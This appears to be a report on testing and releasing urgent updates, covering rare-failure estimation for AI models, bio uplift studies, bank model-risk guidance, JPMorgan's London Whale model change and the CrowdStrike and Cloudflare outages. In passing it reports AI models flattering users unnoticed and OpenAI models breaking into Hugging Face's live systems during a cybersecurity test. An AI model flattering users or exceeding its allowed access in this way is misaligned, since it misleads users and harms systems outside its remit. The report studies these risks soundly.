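These methods estimate how often a known kind of failure happens. To repair the failures, a developer also needs to see what they look like, which is harder to do with little compute. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing realistic examples of behaviours that occur between once in 10 and once in 100,000 answers. The methods that needed less compute, such as writing a prompt that encourages the behaviour, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and gave unrepresentative examples. Training on real examples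 did as well only after about a million runs, many of which went into finding the examples. The study used a very small model and behaviours that a simple text search could detect, so the problem is probably harder with a large model.

This work helps a developer under pressure better estimate a risk it already has in mind, but it is much less useful for a fault that nobody has thought of.

### The evaluations that take longest

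Large automated tests can be fast. If each test conversation takes 30 seconds and the developer runs 1,000 at once, 300,000 conversations take two and a half hours. The main constraint is computing power, so lack of time is seldom a good reason to skip these tests.

Human uplift studies are among the slowest checks. They measure whether people do a dangerous task better with a model's help than without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that designing such a study, getting approval, running it and interpreting the results could take weeks to months.

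Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest published laboratory study of this kind. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to carry out tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. About half could use the leading chatbots and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. So few succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Across all the tasks combined, the best estimate was that chatbots raised success by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

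Even eight weeks of work therefore left the question partly open, and a shorter study would have settled less. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models during those weeks, and participants could use them, so the result does not describe any single version. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) heard about this problem from the 16 practitioners they interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. One proposed remedy is to keep a fixed copy of the model for the whole study, which makes the result cleaner but means that the version tested will be old by the time the result arrives. In an emergency, a developer can realistically only use an existing uplift study and ask whether the update could have changed the answer.

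Uplift studies quickly lose statistical power when the number of participants is cut. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory studies with eight and ten participants, while its own trial had 527 teams. If none of eight people succeeds at a task, the true success rate could still be 31%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests at least 100 people as a starting point for detecting success that happens 1% of the time. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and by the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

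Developers largely decide how long outside red teaming lasts, so it is easy to cut, and some testers have reported getting days where they once had months. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because red teamers search for failures instead of sampling at random. If they find nothing in three days, the developer learns only that these people could not break the model in that time, while a determined attacker may have months. OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers also generally cannot see real users' conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying public conversations is still useful, and an outside group could start at once.

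Testing agents on long tasks is slow because each trial is long. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that current agents can complete some test tasks that would take people weeks. The agents are faster than people, but suppose one run takes ten hours. With 100 runs at a time, 300 clean runs take 30 hours and leave an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take more than three years. More computers would shorten that, but the first result would still take ten hours.

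OpenAI tried a shortcut for testing coding agents. It took about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. Another model simulated the software tools' replies so that GPT-5.5 could not damage anything real. A model used to distinguish the real work from the simulated work did no better than chance. The shortcut probably misses faults that build up over many turns, because the older model produced the earlier turns.

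### What a staged rollout can find

A staged rollout avoids the problem of unrealistic prompts because the prompts come from real users, but the developer sees only the failures that someone reports or a monitor detects.

In the service with 100 million conversations a day, a first stage of 1% covers a million of them. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations therefore affects ten a day. If users report one failure in fifty, the first report takes five days on average. Because reports arrive irregularly, the chance of receiving none is 67% over a two-day stage and 37% over five days.

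On average, the fault affects about 50 conversations before the first report arrives, whatever the size of the stage. In a full release, it would affect 1,000 conversations a day, so the first report would come in a little over an hour. Staging reduces the number of failures after that report. If the developer needs a day to understand the report and withdraw the update, the fault affects another ten conversations in the 1% stage and another 1,000 in a full release.

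One report is rarely strong evidence of a fault, since users of any chatbot complain about many things. If the developer needs five reports to see a pattern, collecting them at 1% of traffic takes 25 days on average. A developer in a hurry will have moved on to larger stages of the rollout long before then.

Automatic monitoring can speed this up considerably. A grader that reads every conversation in the first stage and detects half of the failures would find the first one in about five hours. But if it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, somebody has to sort through 100 false alarms a day to find five real failures. The developer should also compare the new version with the old one over the same days, because Williams and colleagues found that, for many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the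 next.

### When watching after release can replace a test

Monitoring after release can stand in for a test if the harm appears quickly, is easy to see and can be reversed. An update that makes a chatbot put tables in the wrong format meets all three conditions. Users notice at once, some complain, and a rollback ends the problem with little lasting damage.

Monitoring a deployed model catches slow harm too late, because failures accumulate before anyone knows about them. If a model writes insecure code in 1 of 100,000 conversations and the first break-in comes two months later, 60,000 pieces of insecure code may already be in use, and rolling back the model won't repair them.

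Some harm stays hidden however long the developer waits. For example, a model's flattery can go unnoticed when users rate it highly. Similarly, a bank that wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it.

Developers need to test for irreversible harm before release, even when the harm would be obvious straight away, because a single occurrence can be enough to do the damage, as Xun and colleagues point out. Their examples include OpenAI models that broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In a staged rollout where users report one in every fifty failures, about 50 such events would happen before the developer received its first report. That many failures would be acceptable for the sake of releasing an urgent fix today if they were badly formatted tables, but not if they were break-ins.

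## Using a bank's model before its validation is finished

A bank sometimes needs a model before its reviewers have finished testing it. The bank can then use the model provisionally, relying on its output while validation continues, but under limits that it would not place on a validated model. For example, a bank starting a new type of loan might use an unvalidated model to set the interest rates but have a credit officer approve every large loan.

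Limits on using a model before validation is finished help only if they reduce the possible loss by more than they reduce the benefit. Suppose validation takes 60 days and each day without the model costs the bank 10 units of business, so waiting costs 600. The chance of a serious fault is 30%, validation would find 80% of such faults, and a fault that got through would cost 10,000. Validating first would then save 2,400 on average, which is more than the 600 lost by waiting, so the bank should wait.

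If the bank caps its lending at a tenth of the normal volume, the possible loss falls to 1,000 and validation saves only 240. But the cap also cuts the benefit of starting early from 600 to 60, so the bank should still wait. Having a credit officer approve the large loans works better if those loans account for most of the possible loss. If the officer's review reduces the possible loss to 1,500 and preserves 80% of the benefit, starting early gains 480 and costs 360.

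### What American regulators allow

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 17, 2026), usually called SR 26-2, US regulators accept that circumstances such as "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then consider the model's limitations more carefully when deciding whether to use it, tell the people concerned about those limitations, and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use and monitoring its performance more closely.

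The regulators don't define an urgent business need, set a deadline for finishing the validation or specify who may approve the early use. A bank could therefore apply the phrase to a product launch it merely wants to bring forward. Micro Focus's rule for emergency changes is much stricter, because it excludes business improvements.

SR 26-2 is not binding, so the regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A bank that lost a great deal of money through an unvalidated model could therefore face regulatory action, although skipping the validation would not be an offence in itself.

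The regulators exclude generative AI and AI agents from SR 26-2 because they consider these tools too new and fast-changing, and they leave each bank to decide on controls through its general risk management. A bank that hurriedly replaces the model behind its customer-service chatbot therefore does not need the exception, because SR 26-2 does not call for that model to be validated. SR 26-2 does cover older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

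### The 2011 version of the exception

American banks could already use a model before its validation was finished under SR 11-7, the guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and replaced with SR 26-2 in 2026. SR 11-7 let a bank's risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation. The agencies expected other controls on these exceptions, such as a timeline for completing the validation and limits on the model's use.

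Another passage covered models that a bank could not validate before use, for lack of data or another reason. The bank was to document the problem, inform users and senior management, and offset the uncertainty with compensating controls, which are safeguards that stand in for the missing check. If reviewers had already found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or put it under very tight constraints until they were fixed.

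SR 26-2 adds an explicit mention of urgency. The older text did not list acceptable reasons for a temporary exception, so an urgent need would presumably have qualified. The regulators dropped the timeline and the statement that exceptions are temporary, and they no longer say who grants them. These omissions matter because a provisional model without a deadline can easily become permanent. Once the model is working, people in the business have little reason to ask for the validation, and the reviewers have other models to validate.

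For emergency updates, it may matter more that the regulators dropped their 2011 call for banks to validate any material change to a model's structure or technique before implementing it. In 2011 they also described parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank runs the original and adjusted models side by side and compares both with what happened. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original. In 2026 they say only that the timing of validation depends on, among other things, how often and how much a model changes. They still expect banks to validate a model before its first use, but an update to a model that a bank has used for years is not obviously a first use.

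The regulators had a reasonable case for loosening the text. They wanted the effort to match the risk, and a fixed procedure can waste reviewers' time on models that hardly affect the bank. But setting a date for finishing the validation takes almost no effort, even for a minor model, and the regulators could have kept that part.

### Temporary exceptions in Britain

The British rules are more specific. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The authority, which is part of the Bank of England, counts four situations as exceptions:

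- using a model that the bank has not validated or approved
- using a model outside its intended purpose
- continuing to use a model that persistently misses its performance targets
- continuing to use a model whose predictions have not matched real outcomes

A bank should decide in advance which exceptions it would allow for its important models and how staff should report them. That way, it makes part of the decision before anyone is under pressure, much as CISA does with its deadlines for security patches. An exception should be temporary and have senior management's support. The bank should also apply a post-model adjustment, the authority's term for an overlay or other correction to a model's output. Its board should set limits on exceptions as part of deciding how much model risk to accept.

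| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reason for early use | Lack of data or other limitations; none specified for temporary exceptions | Urgent business need, given as an example | Defined in advance by the bank for important models |
| Duration | Temporary, with a timeline for validation | Not specified | Temporary |
| Suggested controls | Limits on use, other compensating controls | Limits on use, closer monitoring | Adjusted output, support of senior management |
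| Material change to an existing model | Validate before implementing | No specific expectation | Compare old and new versions with real outcomes |

SS1/23 sets out expectations, so the two countries' approaches differ less in legal force than in detail. An amendment to SS1/23 in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) makes clear that a bank does not have to meet these expectations to get its own models approved, but leaves the rules on exceptions unchanged.

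Britain has no exclusion for generative AI. According to the web page that introduces the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), the principles apply to every model that informs business decisions, regardless of technology. The definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative output. A language model that summarises loan applications for a credit officer would probably count, so a bank that replaced it before validating the new version would need an exception.

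### Overlays during the pandemic

When economic conditions change abruptly, a bank's old model may fail within weeks, while the data needed to build and validate a new one may take a year or more to arrive. In the United States, unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to almost 15% in April. A credit model built on earlier recessions would have predicted a sharp rise in defaults. But the government sent people money and lenders let many of them postpone payments, and the share of credit-card debt that was overdue fell over the following year.

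The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. In the scenario set in February 2020, unemployment peaked at 10%, and the real figure passed that before the results came out. In June the Federal Reserve published the original results together with rough estimates for three worse scenarios, in which unemployment peaked at between 15.6% and 19.5%. These estimates left out the effects of stimulus payments and expanded unemployment benefits, and were published only for the banks as a group.

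The Federal Reserve also suspended share buybacks and capped dividends at the large banks for the third quarter. Nobody could say which scenario was closest to the truth. The restrictions were compensating controls, because keeping more capital in the banks reduced the harm from relying on the wrong scenario.

A bank whose credit model had failed could recalibrate it by refitting it to recent data, or leave the model alone and adjust its forecast with an overlay. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of loans and loses 40% of the value of each loan that defaults. With unemployment at 12%, its model predicts that 6% of the loans will default, for a loss of £240 million. The bank's staff expect government support to prevent half of those defaults, so they apply an overlay that lowers the predicted default rate to 3% and the predicted loss to £120 million.

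If the bank recalibrates instead, it fits the model to months in which unemployment was very high but only 2% of borrowers defaulted. The new model may treat unemployment as almost irrelevant. It will then predict a loss of around £80 million while the support lasts, and a similar loss after the support ends and borrowers start to default. An overlay is safer here because the staff can remove it when the support stops, and the model keeps its original link between unemployment and default. Recalibration makes more sense when a change is likely to last and the bank has enough new data to measure it.

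Overlays are also quicker because the bank has already validated the underlying model and doesn't have to do so again. But the overlay in the example can do as much damage as a faulty model, because it removes £120 million from the expected loss based on a judgement, and the people making that judgement may be under pressure to report better results.

The Prudential Regulation Authority treats overlays as needing their own review. A bank should report its results with and without the overlay, get approval at a suitably senior level if the model or portfolio is important, and have someone independent check the data, the reasoning and whether the result is plausible. It should decide from the start what would lead it to reduce or remove the overlay. If the bank keeps needing an overlay for the same weakness, the model may be badly designed and need rebuilding.

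Many banks seem not to have reached this standard. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* (2026) reports that control frameworks for overlays are rarely in place. This is fairly weak evidence about banks in general, because Lagan was writing for Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm with an interest in selling advice on the subject. Banks with approval for their own models have had to assess their management of stress-test models against SS1/23 only since April 16, 2026, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026).

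### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

JPMorgan's use of a new value-at-risk model in January 2012 is the best-known case of a bank changing a risk model in a hurry. Value at risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, usually a day, in all but its worst outcomes. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $100 million at 95% confidence expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

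JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One of its traders, Bruno Iksil, was nicknamed the London Whale because his trades were big enough to move the market. In January 2012 the portfolio put the office over its value-at-risk limit on four consecutive days, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*.

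The office waited for a new model rather than reduce its positions, and the bank's chief executive approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, which the bank had also exceeded because of the office's breach. The office's staff had been working on the new model for months, partly because of new international capital rules, so they hadn't started it to escape the limit. But they thought the old model exaggerated the risk and expected the new one to produce a lower figure. The new model came into use at the end of January, and the office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

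JPMorgan's own investigation, published a year later, found that the bank's model reviewers had come under pressure to finish quickly and may have been more willing to overlook problems as a result. They asked for only limited back-testing and did not examine the results closely enough. They also did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's, because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate.

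The reviewers noticed that staff ran the calculation through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data from one to the next, and described the process as error-prone. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the work, but nobody checked whether it had. In effect, the approval was provisional but set no limits on use, so the office could rely fully on the model whether or not it automated the work.

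One of the spreadsheets contained a wrong formula, which lowered the value at risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet snags* (2013) reports. To measure how much a rate had changed, the modeller meant to divide the difference between the new and old values by their average:

(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

(new − old) / (new + old)

The sum is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. A rise from 100 to 110 counted as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Value at risk depends on how much prices and rates move from day to day, so halving the movements made the portfolio look much safer.

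Part of the fall from $132 million to $66 million came from the intended change of method, which would have lowered the figure even with a correct formula, so the fall doesn't show how much the error contributed. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012, and by April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model for these positions since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*.

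### What the model caused and what the trading caused

The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The immediate cause was the trading, since an error in a risk figure does not change what a contract is worth. The traders increased the portfolio's net size from about $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012, and the market then moved against them. The positions were too large to sell quickly without driving prices further down.

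Even a correct value at risk would not have predicted a loss of that size. The old model's figure of $132 million was an estimate for a single day in fairly ordinary conditions, and the eventual loss was 47 times as large.

The new model ended the limit breach just as the traders were about to expand the portfolio. They kept building it until March 23, when the head of the office ordered them to stop, so they worked with the lower figure for about eight weeks. How much this contributed to the loss depends on what the bank would have done if the figure had stayed at $132 million or risen. Most of the loss would probably have been avoided if managers had enforced the limit and frozen the portfolio at its January size, but the model made almost no difference if they would have raised the limit again.

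The second possibility seems more likely. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* notes that the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk measures in the same months, and Senate investigators later counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April. The best counterargument is that value at risk was more visible than the other measures. Breaches of the bank-wide limit were reported to the chief executive, and a second or third request to raise that limit might have led to harder questions.

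*JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, written just after the bank announced an initial $2 billion loss on May 10, reports that experts already disagreed about whether value at risk had contributed to the loss. The news story that Better Markets republished a year later claimed that the new formula had fuelled it. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the formula removed one obstacle to trades the office already wanted to make.

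More than half of the loss appeared after the bank had gone back to its old model. The rollback corrected the risk figure at once, but the bank still owned everything the traders had bought while the figure was wrong.

### Whether the 2026 guidance would have stopped it

SR 26-2 would probably not have stopped JPMorgan, because the bank's reviewers and traders did not heed the guidance already in place. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank changed its model, and it was stricter on almost every relevant point. In it, the Federal Reserve and the OCC called for validation before a material change, warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to error, and pointed out that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

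The phrase "an urgent business need" would not have been much of an obstacle either. The office was over its limit and wanted to keep trading, which a bank could easily describe as urgent, even though the limit was restricting trading as intended. Waiting would have done little harm to anyone else, because the old model still worked and the office could have reduced its positions in the meantime.

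SR 26-2 is weaker on spreadsheets than the guidance it replaced. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, from its definition of a model, and it no longer singles out spreadsheets as a source of error. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model as a whole would still have counted as a model because it relied on statistical theory. The Prudential Regulation Authority comes closest to addressing the actual fault, because it expects a bank to verify that calculations in tools built by its own staff are accurate and that someone else can audit them.

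Closer monitoring, which the American regulators suggest as one control, might have exposed the problem, but slowly. If the reported value at risk was half the correct figure and daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed the reported figure on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. In a month of 20 trading days, the bank would expect four such losses instead of one. If it treated four or more as a warning, it would have a 61% chance of noticing the error within the month and less than a 2% chance of a false alarm with a correct model. With a threshold of six losses over the eight weeks in which the traders were using the new figure, the chance of noticing would rise to 86%, but the traders would have finished building the portfolio by the end of that period.

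Restricting the model's use would have worked immediately. The bank could have calculated the office's value at risk with both models and applied the limit to the higher figure until validation was complete. On the first day the old model gave $132 million and the new one $66 million, so the office would have remained in breach of its limit and gained nothing from a hurried approval. The British rule that a bank should adjust an unvalidated model's output could have had the same effect if the bank had added back the $66 million difference.

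This would have taken very little extra work. When JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May, it recalculated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter with the old one and got $129 million instead of $67 million, so it could evidently still run both. Finding the wrong formula would have been even easier, since anyone who worked out a single rate change by hand would have got twice the spreadsheet's answer.

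## Update routes that bypass ordinary release controls

JPMorgan's new model had to pass a review, though the reviewers rushed it. Some software companies have a second release route that lets certain changes skip most of the usual checks. They build it for changes that can't wait, such as a description of a new attack, but staff come to use it for routine work too. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, two American companies that protect other organisations' computers and websites, have published detailed accounts of how their fast routes failed.

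### Why changes to data skip the checks

Most large programs take some of their behaviour from separate files that the owner can replace without changing the program's code. These files, which engineers call data or configuration, might contain settings, lists of blocked addresses or patterns that identify an attack. Companies usually test new code for days or weeks before releasing it, but they may send out new data every few minutes.

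One reason for the difference is the volume of updates. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each website visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file listing the traits it should consider, and in November 2025 Cloudflare's systems were rebuilding that file every five minutes. Nobody could review each version by hand, and a weeks-old file would be less useful against bot operators who keep changing their methods.

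The need for outside approval is another reason these routes exist. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification tests with the detection files that exist at the time, then keeps sending new detection files after certification. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that each file is "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

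An update that changes only data files can still be unsafe, because data determines which parts of a program run and what values they work on. A new file can therefore make old code do something it has never done before. Skipping the release checks is reasonable only if the program can handle any file it might receive, including a faulty one. The same applies to changes to a chatbot's system prompt or filter threshold.

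### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on each new version of the sensor, installed it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters, and then offered it to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules took a faster route. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it out without a staged rollout.

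In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for rules to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Each rule fills in the template's fields with patterns, which the sensor compares with values describing what the computer is doing. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, because the sensor then did not look up the missing value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard there. The template passed a stress test on March 5, and between then and April 24 CrowdStrike released four rules based on it, also with wildcards in the 21st field.

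On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed that rule because CrowdStrike had built the validator to expect 21 values as well. When the sensor looked for the 21st value, it read memory past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not reliably download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, fewer than 1% of those in use. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

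CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations, intended to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so it was not an emergency update. More than four months had passed since the stress test, which left plenty of time for another one. CrowdStrike had left the necessary checks out when it designed the route, and nobody seems to have dropped a check that day to meet a deadline.

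The company says it released the rules because it trusted the March stress test, the validator and the four earlier successes. None of these was evidence about a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator was particularly weak evidence because it contained the same mistake it was meant to catch. Loading the file onto a single Windows computer would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes.

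Customers had little chance to protect themselves. A cautious company could keep its sensors a version behind, but this did not delay updates to the detection rules.

CrowdStrike described its repairs on August 6:

| Weakness | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values | Automatic check when CrowdStrike builds the sensor | In use from July 27 |
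| The sensor could read past the end of its list | Check added to the sensor, and the missing 21st value supplied | Release to all customers due by August 9 |
| The validator expected 21 values | Only wildcards allowed in the 21st field, with a more general check to follow | General check due by August 19 |
| Tests used only wildcards in the last field | Tests with a specific pattern in every field | Done by August 6 |
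| CrowdStrike did not test each new rule in the sensor | Test of every new rule before release | Done by August 6 |
| No staged rollout | Release in stages, with more control for customers | Done by August 6 |

The first four changes address this fault and similar ones. The last two are more valuable because they can catch faults nobody anticipated. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines first and stopped there, at most about 85,000 would have crashed. If it had started with its own computers, as it already did for new sensor versions, customers might not have been affected at all.

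### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, so a fault in its network can make thousands of sites unreachable at once. On November 18, 2025, a file for its bot-detection model caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

Engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database, which caused the query that built the bot file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit, and the software crashed instead of ignoring the new file and keeping the old one.

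Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but this did not contain the damage. Each time the query ran on a server that already had the change, it produced a bad file, which went to the whole network. If it ran on another server, it produced a good file and the network recovered. For a while, the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an older file.

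The second outage, 17 days later, began with a real emergency. Researchers had disclosed a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted to block attacks on customers who used it. Its firewall examined up to 128 kilobytes of each incoming request's contents. Engineers began gradually raising this limit to one megabyte, using the same kind of route they used for new software.

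During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off using a global configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

The switch made the servers skip a rule. Cloudflare had used it several times before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The servers correctly skipped the test rules, then tried to read results that didn't exist, which caused an error. The bug had been harmless for years, much like the old trading code that cost Knight Capital more than $400 million when the firm accidentally reactivated it in 2012.

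From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC on December 5, the affected sites returned errors to nearly all requests. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that these sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handled. They all used a standard set of firewall rules and an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests between visitors and websites. The newer proxy did not have the bug.

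The engineers followed the written procedure for the switch, but they treated a step with no urgency as if it were as urgent as the security fix. Leaving the testing tool on for another half hour would have done almost no harm. The fix itself protected people from attackers, went out in stages, and caused no outage.

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to handle its own configuration files more carefully, but the work was unfinished in December. It also promised more global kill switches, which are useful for stopping a feature that is doing harm. But using a kill switch changes the live system, and the one used in December put the servers into a state nobody had tested.

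### What Cloudflare had changed by 2026

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the second outage, blamed the gap between the company's two release routes. New software went first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to growing shares of customers, and the company could reverse it automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes went everywhere within seconds. The plan put closing this gap ahead of all other work, with a target of the end of March 2026.

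On May 1, 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, monitors for problems and restores the old settings if necessary. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it should keep using the previous one. If there is no previous file, the company has decided for each service whether to block traffic or let it through with less protection. Cloudflare also prepared emergency access to 18 important internal services because its security systems had slowed engineers during the outages. More than 200 employees practised using this access in April.

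Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible because automated checks detected each fault within about three minutes of the first errors. But Cloudflare says only that configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some fast routes presumably remain.

The safety programme also caused an outage. Cloudflare was replacing a risky manual process for removing customers' internet addresses with an automated one. The new software was supposed to retrieve only the addresses awaiting deletion, but a badly formed request returned all customers' addresses, and the software began deleting them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer stopped it.

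Haste does not explain this failure well, because the code was finished 15 days before Cloudflare deployed it. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take but not what the program would do on its own. The deletions happened one after another, which left three-quarters of the addresses in place, but they continued for 50 minutes because nothing stopped them automatically.

### How often fixes are faulty

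These failures don't show how risky a typical urgent fix is. To find out, researchers have to start with a large set of fixes and count the bad ones.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. They found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. An incorrect fix might leave the original bug partly in place or create a new one. Bugs involving several processes running at once were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes for them were wrong.

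Unfamiliarity with the code seems to be part of the problem. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. In an emergency, such a developer can easily end up writing the fix, because the person who knows the code best may be asleep or on holiday.

Yin and colleagues studied both urgent and non-urgent fixes. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) examined urgent patches to the Firefox web browser. At the time, a change to Firefox normally spent about six weeks in each of three test versions before it reached ordinary users. Developers could ask to move an urgent patch directly into a later version. A patch moved this way missed about six weeks of testing for each version it skipped.

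Castelluccio and colleagues examined 7,267 such requests from September 2014 to August 2016. To find patches that had caused faults, they traced the lines changed or deleted by each later bug fix back to the patch that had last altered them. If that patch predated the bug report, they counted it as the cause. They found that regressions came from 8.8% of urgent patches to the second test version, 8.3% to the third and 7.9% to the public release.

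This method misses faults that nobody reported, and it can blame the wrong patch. The researchers also used keywords to identify fault reports. They checked 380 reports by hand and found that the keywords had caught 78% of the real faults, and that 87% of the reports flagged were genuine. The study's percentages are therefore approximate.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beattie and colleagues | Security patches from 1999 to 2001 that vendors revised or withdrew | 18% |
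| Yin and colleagues | Operating system fixes that were incorrect and affected users | At least 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Castelluccio and colleagues | Urgent Firefox patches that introduced a regression | 7.9% to 8.8% |

*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a similar estimate from the software researcher Capers Jones: roughly 7% of repairs add a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex and badly structured programs. A developer with no better information could reasonably start by assuming a 10% to 20% chance that a fix has some fault. The chance of a serious fault must be lower.

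The replacement for a faulty fix can also be faulty. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied regression fixes that caused further regressions. If 20% of fixes are faulty and each attempt is independent, one problem in 25 will need at least three attempts. The real figure may be higher, because code that was hard for the first developer to fix will often be hard for the second.

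### What the Firefox patches suggest about haste

Urgent patches to the public release had skipped the most testing, yet surprisingly they did no worse than other urgent patches. The differences between the three percentages could easily be due to chance, because Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, uplifted patches for only 231 issues to the public release, and 7.9% of those is about 18 faulty cases. Castelluccio and colleagues also counted only urgent patches, so their results don't show how much risk the skipped testing added.

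Careful selection may explain part of the result. Release managers, who were independent of the code's authors and reviewers, had to approve every urgent patch. They became stricter as the release date approached, and if they doubted a fix, they asked testers to confirm that it worked. The median time to approve a patch for the public release was about half an hour, compared with three days to reject one. An independent review doesn't have to delay an urgent fix by much, at least when the case for it is clear.

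The best warning sign of a faulty patch was its size. For the public release, the median faulty patch had 108 lines, compared with 27 for the median sound patch. This is a good reason to keep an emergency fix small and leave other improvements for later.

In the two test versions, faulty patches tended to come from developers with more previous work on Firefox, which seems to contradict Yin and colleagues. Perhaps experienced developers take on harder problems. A developer can also know a program well without knowing the file that needs fixing.

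The release managers were surprised that urgent fixes for crashes and security flaws often caused regressions, but later thought that the urgency might have lowered the quality of the fixes. This is a sensible guess from people who know the work, but the study can't separate the effects of urgency from those of difficulty. For example, a flaw in how a browser manages memory would be hard to fix even with plenty of time.

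### The fixes that nobody writes about

Companies publish post-mortems when something goes badly wrong but seldom write about emergency fixes that worked. *Auto Fail*, for example, lists automatic updates that went wrong up to 2013, many of them from antivirus companies. These companies release updates far more often than most software makers, so they would have more failures even if they were just as careful.

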